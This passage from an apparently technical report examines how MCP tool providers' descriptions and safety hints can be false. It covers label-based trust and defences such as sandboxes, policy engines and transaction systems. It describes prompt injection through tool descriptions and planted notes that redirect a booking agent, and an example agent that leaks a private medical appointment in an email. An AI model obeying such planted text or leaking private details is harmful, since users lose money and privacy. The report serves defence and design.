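Hidden functions can be much more serious. Li and colleagues describe longport-mcp, a server that connects agents to a trading interface. Its documentation doesn't mention the functions for placing and cancelling orders, so someone could install it to look up share prices without realising that an agent might trade through it. They also found that zerops-mcp, documented as offering read-only access to GitHub, contains a function that changes users' information. In both cases the gap is in the documentation, so a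 host that displayed the full list of tools could still warn the user, as long as those functions were on it.

The most worrying case is an overclaim. Shi and colleagues found a tool for submitting orders to an exchange called MAX whose description included the sentence "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution." The code submits the order immediately. A host's developer who believed the description might reasonably leave out the host's own dialog to avoid asking twice, and orders would then go through without the user's approval. The same would happen with `book_flight` if the travel company promised to confirm every purchase but its code didn't.

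The type of mismatch therefore doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. Most overclaims waste time, but a false claim about a safeguard can cost money. Most undeclared side effects deserve attention, though Shi and colleagues also count a document tool that only leaves intermediate files on the disk. Their percentages can't be converted into a share of dangerous tools, because tools with undeclared side effects make up about 2.5% of all 19,200 and an unknown number of the other mismatches are also dangerous.

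A more useful test is whether an accurate description would have changed anyone's decision. By that test, the missing confirmation matters a great deal and the twelve airlines hardly matter. Some cases depend on the user. One tool's description is "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR", but the code uploads the file to an outside service. Shi and colleagues read this as a false promise of local processing, though "local" could refer just to the file, which would make the description incomplete rather than false. Under either reading, the upload would matter to someone converting a medical report but not to someone converting a restaurant menu.

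### How honest providers get it wrong

None of these studies can establish what a developer intended. Deliberate deception certainly occurs, but many of the errors have ordinary explanations.

Some tools may lack descriptions because their developers misunderstand MCP's software kit. If a Python developer writes a short comment at the start of a function, the kit uses it as the tool's description. A developer who doesn't know this may leave the comment out, and the kit then publishes the tool without a description. Shi and colleagues suggest this as one reason why 2,170 tools had no description to check.

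In a collection of 10,831 servers, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports 3,449 cases where the description gives the wrong meaning for a parameter and 3,093 where it doesn't explain what the tool returns. A wrong parameter meaning can make a call harmful even when the agent's decision was correct. For example, if a refund tool's description says the amount is in euros but the code expects cents, the agent will refund a hundredth of what it intended.

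A large share of promised functions don't exist. Shi and colleagues suggest that these overclaims may arise when a developer describes the planned tool, publishes an early version and never finishes it.

Developers also repeat their own mistakes. On servers with several flagged tools, 66% of those tools had the server's most common kind of mismatch. Developers may have copied a template or repeatedly left out the same detail, such as a log that every tool writes to. If they used a template, correcting it could fix the mismatch across the whole server.

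Finally, a description can become false when the code changes. Afsar cites a study by Bharti, who followed 19,099 servers in the registry for 89 days and found that only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten. This is weak evidence that descriptions become outdated, because a description doesn't need rewriting if the code stays the same, and the registry's entries describe servers, not individual tools. A better study would search each project's history for changes to a tool's behaviour that left its description unchanged. DCIChecker and MCPDiFF each examined only one version of the code, so they can't distinguish descriptions that became outdated from those that were wrong from the start.

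Shi and colleagues recommend that developers prevent drift by maintaining descriptions together with the code. The travel company could store the length of a hold in one place and have its software insert that number into the description of `hold_seat`, so that changing the limit would also change the description. This works for numbers and fixed conditions, but a person still has to notice when a new feature adds a side effect.

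### Whether the hints themselves are true

All of this evidence concerns prose. No published study appears to have compared all four hints with the code on a large scale, although hosts such as Codex CLI already skip dialogs based on the hints. In the closest study, Yao and colleagues judged from the code which tools were destructive. Their remaining 5.4% consisted of destructive tools declared read-only or non-destructive. They define "destructive" more broadly than MCP does, so some of those tools may be labelled correctly, and the figure is not an error rate for the hints.

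Most of the methods for a proper study already exist. DCIChecker extracts sensitive operations and found 3,606 network calls in its collection. A researcher could look for those calls in tools declared closed-world, and for writes to files or databases in tools declared read-only. For `idempotentHint`, a researcher could call each tool twice in a test environment and compare the results, as Kovalenko and Redchych did with the simulated functions in CAREFUL-Bench. `destructiveHint` would be the hardest to check, since CAREFUL-Bench's annotators disagreed about almost a quarter of the functions that write.

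Such a study would also have to define what counts as a change, which MCP's definition of `readOnlyHint` leaves unclear. If the researchers counted every log entry as a change, they would probably find a very high error rate that meant little to users.

These methods may not work for a growing share of MCP servers. In Afsar's two counts of the registry, taken 39 days apart, the share of servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7%. A remote provider may publish no code, and if it does, an outsider can't easily confirm that the provider is running the same code. The outsider can still test a remote tool by calling it. Testing `search_flights` this way costs little, but testing `book_flight` means buying a ticket unless the travel company offers a test mode.

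## What a declaration is worth when the provider may be lying

A provider can easily label a tool read-only when it isn't. If the host skips the approval dialog for read-only tools, the user then loses the chance to refuse the call. A malicious provider will therefore claim that a tool is read-only whenever the claim is plausible.

### How much a read-only label reassures

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 tools are malicious, that all the malicious tools claim to be read-only, and that 60% of the honest tools truthfully claim the same.

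| | Claims to be read-only | Doesn't claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious tools | 100 | 0 |
| Honest tools | 5,940 | 3,960 |

Before looking at a tool's label, a host should put the chance of malice at 1%. If the tool claims to be read-only, the chance becomes:

```
0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.60) = 0.01 / 0.604 ≈ 1.7%
```

In the illustration, the read-only label slightly raises the probability that the provider is malicious. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) uses Bayes' rule to show that a label should make people more confident only if trustworthy parties carry it more often than untrustworthy ones. Here, malicious providers would have to claim read-only less than 60% of the time, but they have a reason to claim it more often because it lets them skip the dialog. For flight searches, where perhaps 95% of honest tools would carry the label, it would raise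 the estimated probability of malice only from 1% to 1.05%.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman tested the condition on TRUSTe, which was paid by the websites it certified. Edelman reported that in a sample of more than 500,000 leading sites, 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites for spam and harmful downloads, and Edelman sat on its advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. The reply described TRUSTe's efforts but gave no competing figure for how many certified sites were untrustworthy. An MCP hint has less backing than the seal did, because the provider fills it in and nobody has to check it.

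Justin Spahr-Summers asked what a host can do with an untrustworthy flag. When the provider may be malicious, the host therefore needs some other reason to believe it. If the host accepts labels only from publishers whose tools are malicious one time in 10,000, about one in 6,000 of their labelled tools is malicious, and all of that improvement comes from the choice of publishers.

### Privacy declarations written for a browser

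Ordinary providers respond to the same incentive. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a web standard published in 2002, let a website send a short string of codes with its cookies to declare what data it collected and why. By default, Microsoft's Internet Explorer rejected cookies from third parties that sent no declaration or an unsatisfactory one. MCP's defaults also treat a missing declaration cautiously.

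*Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) collected these P3P declarations from 33,139 websites. About 34% had errors that a program could detect, such as missing or contradictory codes, yet 99% would have passed Internet Explorer's check, which looked only for objectionable codes and ignored meaningless ones. Amazon's entire declaration was "AMZN", which isn't a P3P code. Microsoft's support site recommended an invalid declaration as a way around cookie blocking, and that declaration appeared 2,756 times in the sample.

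Internet Explorer 10 and 11 had an option to reject declarations with undefined codes, according to Microsoft (2013). But a declaration can contain only valid codes and still be false. One declaration, which a blog had recommended for getting cookies past the browser, contained no detectable errors and appeared 4,360 times. Leon and colleagues examined 30 of the sites that used it. They found no privacy policy on half of them, and none of the other sites' policies properly matched the codes.

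Most of these site owners probably just wanted their cookies to work. MCP developers have a similar motive. Taylor, for example, added `readOnlyHint` to stop ChatGPT from listing a server's tools as write tools. The label was true, but another developer could copy the fix without checking whether their own tools are read-only. The more dialogs hosts skip for labelled tools, the less safe it is to assume that honest providers' labels are true.

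Lying also carried little legal risk. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P declaration was legally binding, but by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had not acted against a deceptive one.

### Accepting warnings but not reassurances

A host can accept a warning such as `destructiveHint: true` from anyone, but it should ignore a reassurance such as `readOnlyHint: true` unless it has independent reason to trust the provider. Under this rule, a provider gains no more by lying than by leaving the fields blank.

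Two recent designs apply the same principle to other decisions. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a rule for when a host should ask the user to approve a tool again. The host asks if the provider raises a warning, for example by dropping a read-only label, but it never relies on the provider's word that an argument is harmless. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026), a provider declares where its tool sends data, but the declaration can't expand what any destination is allowed to receive.

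A provider can't easily use MCP's annotations to make false warnings about competitors, because it can annotate only its own tools, and a false warning mainly puts off its own users. The danger is greater where one party can warn about another's tools, as security scanners do. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports on a scanner that judges the descriptions in MCP's official registry. Of the scanner's 18,543 current verdicts, 747 applied to text that the provider had since replaced, and some of those were unfavourable. An honest provider could therefore fix a bad description and still carry the warning. A host should accept any provider's warnings about that provider's own tools, but it needs grounds for trusting warnings about somebody else's.

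False warnings can also wear users out. One extra dialog takes a few seconds, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed more dangerous commands after they had answered many requests. A cautious provider that marks every tool as destructive makes users less attentive to other providers' dialogs too, and a malicious provider could do this deliberately. A host could count the dialogs that each server causes and offer to switch off the server that causes the most. The provider would then bear some of the consequences of its false warnings, but this would also penalise a server whose tools really are dangerous.

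### Honest mistakes

The protocol's maintainers reply that hints can be useful even if some servers get them wrong, and the illustration supports them. If every malicious tool and every honest tool without the read-only label changes something, then 40.6% of all tools change something, but only 1.7% of those labelled read-only do. The label is very good evidence of what an honest provider's tool does, though poor evidence of whether the provider is honest. A host that mainly guards against the model calling the wrong tool by mistake can therefore make good use of the label.

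For now, carelessness seems more common than malice. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) scanned code from 14,353 servers in the official registry and found no overt instructions hidden in tool descriptions. The most common serious weakness was a server that accepted connections without authentication, often because of a careless default setting. The scan could have missed hidden instructions, because it recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories and could miss disguised text. It also didn't look for false labels, so it can't replace the illustration's 1% with a measured figure.

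Even if malicious providers are rare, they can choose the most valuable target, whereas the damage from an honest mistake is accidental. Skipping the dialog for an unknown provider's flight search may be a reasonable risk if the tool receives only a route and a date, but it is much less reasonable if the tool can read the traveller's mailbox.

Keeping the dialog doesn't protect much against a lying provider either. It typically shows the tool's name and arguments, and a request to search for flights to Lisbon would look the same from a malicious `search_flights` as from a legitimate one, so the traveller would have no reason to refuse.

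### Descriptions that work as instructions

A false `readOnlyHint` can mislead only a program or person that relies on it, but a tool's description and the text about each argument in its input schema can also influence the model directly. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the protocol doesn't validate this text and that models may treat it as instructions. Microsoft (2026) therefore advises companies to review a changed tool description as strictly as a change to the agent's own system prompt. SpellSmith's added warnings made GPT-4o much more cautious, and a hostile provider can influence a model in the same way for its own purposes.

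This gives yes-or-no fields an advantage over prose. A host can accept `destructiveHint: true` from an untrusted provider without showing the model any text the provider wrote. If the warning is in the description, the host has to show the model the rest of the description too, so the rule about accepting warnings from anyone doesn't apply to prose.

One server's text can also influence how the model uses another server's tools, because the model reads all the definitions together. Text from a weather server can affect when the model calls `book_flight`, even if the travel company's own definition is accurate and hasn't changed. Two servers can also offer tools with similar names, and the model may pick the wrong one. A host therefore can't vet servers one at a time and assume the combination is safe. It can reduce the risk by switching on only the servers a task needs and showing which server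 each tool belongs to. It should also decide in its own code whether `book_flight` needs approval, so that text in the model's context can't alter the decision.

### Changes after approval

Even a declaration that was true when the user approved the tool may later become false. Suppose the travel company adds an optional `card_id` argument to `book_flight`. The traveller approved a tool that charged one saved card, but the model can now choose among several. A developer would still consider the update compatible, because every old call works.

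Ameur and colleagues found a real change of this kind in Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. One release added an argument that selects the command interpreter, so a rule written for one interpreter no longer controlled what could run.

They then checked whether eight MCP products, including development kits, host applications and a scanner, ask for approval again when a tool starts accepting more than before. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine did so. VS Code, for example, ties an approval to the tool's name, so it still applies after the change. They couldn't determine the behaviour of Cursor and Claude Desktop from the documentation.

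Bharti measured how often server descriptions change in the official registry, using 120 snapshots taken over 89 days from April to July 2026. On average, 3.3% of the servers present at the start of a period changed their description within 30 days, and 6.9% did within 89 days. (The 8.6% that Afsar cites from the same study is probably higher because it includes servers that joined later, and new servers change most.) Three-quarters of servers never changed any part of their registry entry, and the 5% that changed most often made 61% of all changes to entries.

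Bharti tested rechecking mainly the servers that change often, and found that rechecking the top 5% would catch only about a fifth of the existing servers whose descriptions changed next. Few servers had any earlier description change to rank them by. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever it changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry.

These figures describe a registry summary of at most 100 characters, not the tool descriptions that models read. A provider can rewrite every tool without changing the summary. Kraishan points out that the registry doesn't store tool definitions, so nobody can use it to see how they have changed.

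Kraishan's own count of servers that changed their description looks much higher, at 36%, but it covers only the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, over a period of up to eleven months. That is about 15% of all 21,643 servers. Another 4.2% of the multi-version servers kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but the registry can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed the server.

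### The cost of asking again

A host can detect changes to a definition by storing a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. Developers call this pinning. If anyone alters a character, the new text will almost certainly produce a different hash. The host then has to decide which changes justify asking the user again.

Ameur and colleagues compared four rules on 604 releases of 39 public servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026:

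| When the host asks again | Questions about existing tools | Changes to the definition that it accepts silently |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the name, description or input schema changes | 2,004 | None of these |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 | New descriptions |
| The tool might accept something it didn't before | 645 | New descriptions and stricter schemas |
| Old calls might stop working | 617 | New descriptions and 412 schema changes that let the tool accept more |

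The third rule, their own, compares what the old and new schemas allow for each argument and raises a question unless the comparison establishes that the new schema allows nothing extra. It also covers default values, because a new default can change what happens when the model leaves an argument out. The rule catches all 412 changes in the last row, with only 28 more questions than the compatibility rule.

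No single user would see all these questions, since they cover 39 servers over 21 months. Under the strictest rule, the official reference servers caused about one question for every three updates, while the popular third-party servers caused about eight per update.

The third rule leads to fewer questions partly because it ignores descriptions. Of the 2,004 questions under the strictest rule, 807 concerned only a changed description or title. If descriptions can work as instructions, it isn't safe to assume those questions are unnecessary. A host could instead keep showing the model the description that the user approved, which would require no question. But then, if the travel company cut its holds from thirty minutes to ten and updated the description, the model would still be given the old figure.

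A host that trusts some providers' reassurances also has to watch for new reassurances from them. If the travel company adds `readOnlyHint: true` to `book_flight` after the traveller has approved the tool, the host could stop showing the confirmation dialog even though the schema hasn't changed. The host should keep the dialog until somebody has checked the new claim.

### What signatures and hashes prove

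A stored hash can reveal that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. A digital signature can help with this, because the provider signs the definition with a secret key and anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder signed exactly that text. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a proposal, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, in which providers sign their definitions and give each version a fixed identifier. Any functional change would then need a new signature and new authorisation from the user.

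| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a definition | The holder of a particular key signed this exact text | Whether the text is true |
| Stored hash of a definition | The text is the same as when the host stored it | Whether it was ever true, and whether the code has changed |
| Stored hash of an installed package | The files in the package are the same | What the code does, and what happens on any remote service it calls |

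A signature lets a host that has good reason to trust a publisher confirm that a definition came from that publisher. It also makes it harder for the publisher to deny having made a false declaration. But as Aun and colleagues point out, even a valid signature on a tool's code proves only who published it, not what it does when it runs.

The gap is widest for remote servers, because the host receives their definitions and results but never their code. *ProbeID* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated identical calls to tools on 16 servers. From 22 days onward, the same seven tools gave responses that differed from their initial ones, although no server's recorded version number had changed. At least one of these tools reported current conditions, so its answers should change. For the others, an outsider who sees only the responses may be unable to tell whether the data or the code changed.

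Ameur and colleagues also staged a case in which a server changed its behaviour but not its definition, and none of the rules they tested blocked it. The travel company could likewise sign an accurate definition of `book_flight` on Monday and start adding a hidden fee on Tuesday without invalidating the signature or changing the hash.

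## Technical means of enforcing a declaration

A host that can stop a tool from violating its declaration doesn't need to check whether the declaration is true. Suppose a PDF converter claims to be closed-world and the host runs it without network access. If the claim is true, the user notices no difference. If the converter secretly uploads every file to an outside service, like one that DCIChecker flagged, the upload fails and the document stays on the machine. A false claim then breaks the provider's tool, whereas under MCP's hints it can lead the host to skip a confirmation dialog.

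How far this works depends on the property and on where the tool runs:

| Declaration | Enforcement for a local tool | Enforcement for a remote tool | Where enforcement stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read-only files | A credential that permits only reading | The provider can still change its own records |
| Closed-world | No network access | None, because the call itself leaves the machine | The caller can't follow data once the provider has it |
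| Only adds, never deletes | A temporary copy, which the host compares with the original before saving | A credential without the right to delete | The service may not offer such a credential |
| Safe to repeat | A fresh copy for each attempt | An idempotency key | The server has to honour the key |
| Needs something to be true first | A host rule about order and arguments | The server's own check on every call | Neither program may be able to observe the condition |
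| Spends at most €450 | A limit on the card | A limit on the card | The limit caps the loss but can't pick the right ticket |
| Reversible | A saved copy | A hold that lapses, or a delayed deletion | Outsiders may already have reacted |

### Running local tools in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system limits the files a program can open and the addresses it can reach. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes one for commands that an agent runs. Each command can read the system files it needs but can write only to a temporary copy of the user's working folder. The network is off by default. If a tool's declaration includes network access, the sandbox allows and logs traffic to a list of approved addresses. When a command finishes, the sandbox lists every file the command created, changed or deleted.

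Here the declaration works as a request for access. If a provider requests less access than its tool needs, the tool fails. Any unnecessary access it requests is visible in the declaration.

A tool limited to reading local files can still delete records on somebody else's server if it has network access and a saved password. To enforce `readOnlyHint`, a host therefore has to control network access and credentials as well as file permissions. A sandbox also can't check what a tool returns, so a malicious converter can put instructions for the agent in its output even without network or write access.

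Many local servers do little more than pass requests to a remote service. A local server for GitHub has to reach GitHub. The sandbox can block every other address, but what the server can do on GitHub depends on GitHub and the credentials it receives.

### Limiting what a remote tool receives

The caller sees `book_flight` as a single call, but Trofimov and Novikov point out that for the travel company it is a workflow of operations hidden from the caller. A company that builds both the agent and its tools can establish the properties of each operation itself, whereas a host that connects to a third party's server has only the information the interface provides.

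The caller can then control only the credentials it hands over and the data it sends. The traveller can pay with a virtual card limited to €450, and the host can send `search_flights` a route and a date without the traveller's name. In the PocketOS incident, a token limited to the task would have blocked the deletion, regardless of the model's assumptions about it.

The protection a credential gives depends on who checks it. The bank checks the card limit, so the limit holds even if the travel company is dishonest. If the company issues its own read-only token, it also controls the server that enforces it, so the token protects the traveller from the model's mistakes but not from a dishonest company.

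### From labels to rules

Credentials give only coarse control when the danger lies in how data moves between tools. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which there is no attacker and every tool does what its provider said it would. A calendar assistant notices that a user's appointment at a sexual health clinic clashes with a work meeting, so it moves the meeting and emails the colleague, mentioning the clinic appointment.

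They propose that MCP servers must declare three labels: what a tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. Labels can also apply to single pieces of data, such as the title of one event. Software outside the model intercepts each call and applies four kinds of rule:

| Rule | What it does | Example for the calendar assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses | Private event details can't go into an email |
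| Mustlist | Requires a further call | After changing an event, email every attendee |
| Allowlist | Permits without asking | The first email to each attendee about a change |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | An email that would include a private detail |

If the appointment has the label `private` and `send_email` has the label `external_write`, the host can use those labels to block an email containing the appointment's details, even if it has no way to detect that a clinic visit is sensitive.

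The hard part is tracking the data, because once the model has read the calendar, anything it writes may draw on what it read. The strictest rule would forbid all emails after a call to `list_events`, but then the assistant couldn't email anyone to say that a meeting had moved. A less strict rule is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes.

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in Alloy, a program that checks every possible sequence of steps in a formal model, up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, and harmless sequences such as rescheduling a meeting and notifying people still worked. This is evidence that the rules are consistent with each other, but not that they work with a real model and real servers, because the policy engine has not been built yet. Doshi and colleagues also assumed that the labels were correct. They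 think a company could probably trust the labels on its own tools, while an open market would need trusted vendors or some form of certification.

### A working policy system

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy system that works with existing tools and needs no new labels. The system checks every call the agent makes to its tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the call's arguments. Forbidding rules take priority, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows.

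The original `book_flight` takes only a `hold_id`, so no rule about its arguments could limit the price. Suppose the travel company adds a `max_price` argument and its server refuses to charge more. A traveller asks for a flight to Lisbon costing up to €450, and the agent holds a seat. The rule could then be:

```
allow book_flight
  when { hold_id == "LIS-204" and max_price <= 450 }
```

If the model proposes `book_flight` with hold `LIS-204` and a maximum of €412, both conditions are true and Progent forwards the call. If a note planted in the search results causes the model to hold a different seat and try to book it, the model might propose hold `LIS-377` with a maximum of €900. No rule allows that call, so Progent returns an error with an instruction to continue the user's task, and the travel company never receives the call.

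Few people would write such rules for every trip, so a language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model then proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each proposal with the current policy. Progent automatically accepts a change that only removes permissions, such as replacing "any hold" with `LIS-204`. A change that would permit a new call needs approval, as about 6% of the updates in one benchmark did. If the planted note also fools the model that writes the policy, the attacker gets only a request for approval.

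In the AgentDojo benchmark, agents do banking, travel and office tasks while reading content that contains planted instructions. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept task success about the same. In this test, every request for new permissions was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining ones used malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful tools. Progent enforces its policy exactly, but the model that writes the policy still relies on the providers' descriptions, which can be misleading.

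The AgentDojo agents also had standing permission to use tools that the researchers knew were read-only and harmless. If a host instead built its list of permitted tools from `readOnlyHint`, any provider could get a tool onto the list by marking it read-only.

### What enforcement adds and costs

Progent looks more expensive in a later test by the developers of a competing system. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, ran both on AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

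| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 73.1% | 9.6% |
| Progent | 73.6% | 60.6% | 1.5% |
| TraceGrant | 80.7% | 77.3% | 0.0% |

Progent lost almost 12 points on ordinary tasks in this test, a drop its own developers hadn't seen. The teams tested different models, and each had an interest in the outcome, so the loss probably varies a good deal between deployments.

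TraceGrant also writes its policy before the agent reads outside content, but its policy covers more. It lists the permitted actions, the required steps, where each important argument may come from, and what must be true before the agent can report success. For the Lisbon trip, the policy could require the `hold_id` to come from a result of `hold_seat`, so the agent could not make the purchase with a hold ID it found on a web page.

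Two of the experiments come close to directly comparing a hint with a contract. In the first, Liao and colleagues gave the agent a plan in ordinary language but did not enforce it. The agent broke the task's requirements in 42.4% of runs, and 3.3% of attacks succeeded. With the full system, both figures were zero, but the agent completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks (80.7% against 84.0%). In the second experiment, the researchers kept the policy but switched off the check on each call, then submitted 82 forbidden calls directly. Of these, 88.6% went through, compared with none when the check was on.

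TraceGrant's guarantee holds only if the data it accepts as evidence is authentic. If the travel company's server returns a reference to the wrong seat, TraceGrant accepts it because it comes from the approved source.

### What a provider can enforce on its own server

An honest travel company can enforce much of its declaration without any host's cooperation, because every purchase passes through its server. Pan and Hou describe a server that handles each call in a fixed order. It checks the form of the arguments, whether the caller's role may use the tool, and whether the record belongs to the caller's part of the organisation. Then it assesses the risk, obtains approval if necessary, and runs the call. The travel company could likewise check that the hold is still live, that the card works and that the fare is below `max_price`. It should repeat these checks on every call, since a card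 that worked when the agent held the seat may have expired by the time the agent buys it.

Pan and Hou's design also separates previewing an action from carrying it out. The preview returns a summary of what would change, without changing anything. Their text requires a preview before every irreversible action, but their formal description of the protocol includes a path that skips it. The travel company could close that path by having `preview_booking` return the fare, the refund terms and a single-use code. `book_flight` would then require the code, and the server would reject the code if the fare had changed.

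This guarantees that the purchase matches the preview, but not that the traveller saw it, because the model can supply the code itself, just as it can set a `confirm` flag. Approval has to come through a channel the agent can't use. For example, the company could show the fare in its own app and accept an answer only from there. An emailed code would be a poor choice if the agent can search the traveller's mailbox.

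TraceGrant uses such a procedure for suspicious calls. It shows the user the exact tool and arguments over a separate, authenticated channel. The approval is valid once, for a short time, and only for those arguments, so a traveller's approval of €412 does not cover a call for €900.

If nobody answers a request for approval, a careful server refuses the call. In Yao and colleagues' calculation, this rule blocked 71% of destructive calls when the answer had to come through the host. Asking through the company's own app would avoid depending on the host, but some calls would still be refused. If an agent finds a cheap seat at three in the morning, the thirty-minute hold will probably lapse before the traveller wakes up. Pan and Hou's server saves the arguments and suspends the request until somebody decides, which suits a maintenance ticket better than a seat. AgentDojo has no user to ask,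 so calls for which TraceGrant required approval never ran. Liao and colleagues count the resulting failures in the completion rates above.

A provider can also make the host's checks easier or harder through the arguments its tools accept. Pan and Hou recommend that tools accept descriptions such as "downtown branch" and find the matching record themselves, so that the model doesn't have to invent an identifier. But if `book_flight` accepted "the cheap one on Friday", a Progent rule couldn't tie the purchase to one hold. Exact arguments seem worth the inconvenience for calls that spend money.

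### Holding effects back until the task is settled

Rules decide whether a call may run. A host can also delay its effects until it knows how the rest of the task turned out. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, group related calls into a transaction, which the host either completes or abandons. What happens to each call depends on its class:

| Class | During the task | If the host completes the transaction | If the host abandons it |
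|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Runs immediately | The effect stands | Atomix runs the undo step |
| Bufferable | Waits | Runs | Never runs |
| Irreversible | Waits, and the agent learns that it is queued | Runs | Never runs |

In the travel example for Atomix, the system lets the agent's refundable reservations for a flight, a hotel and a car go through immediately but holds the confirmation email. Before releasing the email, Atomix closes the list of calls, waits for any earlier work on the same records to finish, and checks that nothing the agent relied on has changed.

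A test of Atomix used 500 emails from failed tasks, which should not have been sent, and a matching set of 500 that should have been. Atomix released none of the first set and all of the second. Without transactions, all 500 unwanted emails were sent. With undo steps alone, 400 were sent, because a sent email cannot be undone.

These results depend on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately put the email tool in the wrong class, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. In a separate test, labels that named too few of the records a tool touches led to conflicting changes in 66 of 200 runs. Naming too many caused no violations, but it makes unrelated work wait.

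The labels come from adapters, short pieces of code (about 17 lines per tool) that someone on the host's side writes, not the provider. A developer who filled in the labels from MCP's hints could easily repeat the deliberate mistake, because MCP treats sending an email as additive and therefore non-destructive.

Delaying a call can cause problems. A queued `book_flight` returns no ticket number for the agent's next step, and the hold may expire before the call runs. Atomix also doesn't check whether an action makes sense. In one test, it released all 22 invalid actions until the researchers added a separate check, which stopped them all.

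Cordon, the system with the sandbox, also records where information came from. It keeps local changes in the temporary copy and outgoing messages in an outbox, then examines them together at the end. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a Slack message. Each step looks reasonable, but the record connects the message to the key through the summary, so Cordon can hold back the message.

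Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all of them, versions of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. They built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon targets, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. With a user who approved everything, Cordon raised the average task time from 26 seconds to 31 and required an average of one approval per task. On samples from two ordinary benchmarks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it.

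Cordon doesn't need an accurate declaration for local commands. In one test, a routine-looking helper script added a line to the settings for remote logins, and Cordon found the change in the temporary copy and discarded it. Cordon can't check a remote tool's changes this way, so it depends on a specification of what the tool reads, writes and sends. Suppose the travel company offers `check_fare`, described as a lookup, and the tool secretly charges the card. If the adapter or specification repeats that description, Atomix and Cordon will both let the call through at once, because they hold back only what somebody has labelled as an effect. Chen and colleagues have Cordon reject or log tools that lack a description of their effects, but this doesn't catch false descriptions.

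Even with accurate labels, Atomix and Cordon give only partial coverage. Trofimov and Novikov judge from the systems' stated abilities that Atomix covers three of their eight anomalies fully and three partly, while Cordon covers one fully and three partly. Neither system can do anything about an outsider who has already reacted.

### Which declarations can become contracts

A declaration can be enforced against a dishonest provider only if another party controls a step that the effect depends on. The operating system controls a local tool's access to files and the network, so it can enforce read-only and closed-world claims about them. The host controls which calls it forwards, so it can enforce limits on arguments, the order of calls and the need for approval. A bank controls card payments, so it can enforce spending limits.

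An honest provider can enforce more of its declarations by checking them in code. If the travel company's server accepts each hold only once, a model that calls `book_flight` twice with the same hold can't book the flight twice. This protects the traveller from the model's mistakes, but the traveller still has to trust the company to run the check.

A remote provider may claim that it changes nothing, keeps no copy of the data or treats repeated calls as one. The caller can't enforce these claims, however carefully the host is built, so they remain hints. The caller can only limit the damage if they are false, for example by withholding anything sensitive from `search_flights`. Such claims will matter more as more providers offer their servers only remotely.

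## Review by app directories and registries

A traveller can't check whether the travel company's server really changes nothing during a flight search, but a company that runs a directory of tools can test the server before listing it. OpenAI runs such a directory for ChatGPT and Codex, and Anthropic runs one for Claude. Both require annotations, which MCP leaves optional, and both can refuse or remove a server whose declarations are false.

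### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI lists MCP servers as parts of plugins. Under OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, providers must set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` to true or false for every tool. Providers don't have to set `idempotentHint`, but they should make tools safe to retry where possible or state when a retry may repeat an effect.

OpenAI's definition of "destructive" is broader than MCP's because it includes messages and transactions that nobody can reverse. The travel company would have to mark `book_flight` as destructive but not `hold_seat`, while under MCP's definitions the two tools have identical annotations. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* also counts writing a log as a change, so the weather tool that records each user's city couldn't be marked read-only. These rules are clearer than MCP's, but a server normally sends the same annotations to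 every host, and `destructiveHint: true` doesn't show other hosts which definition the provider followed.

OpenAI used to ask providers for a detailed justification of each annotation. Now a provider explains an annotation only when appealing against an automated finding. The review requirements still mention justifications, but they state that an explanation can't override the field. A provider that describes a tool as "functionally read-only" while sending `readOnlyHint: false` has to correct the annotation. Dropping the justifications probably does little to weaken protection against dishonest providers, because they can invent a justification as easily as a false value.

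Before submitting a plugin, the provider must verify its identity and prove that it controls the server's domain. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a scan imports the tool definitions and lists any problems, and the provider then supplies five requests that the plugin should handle, three that it should not carry out, and a test account if the service needs a login.

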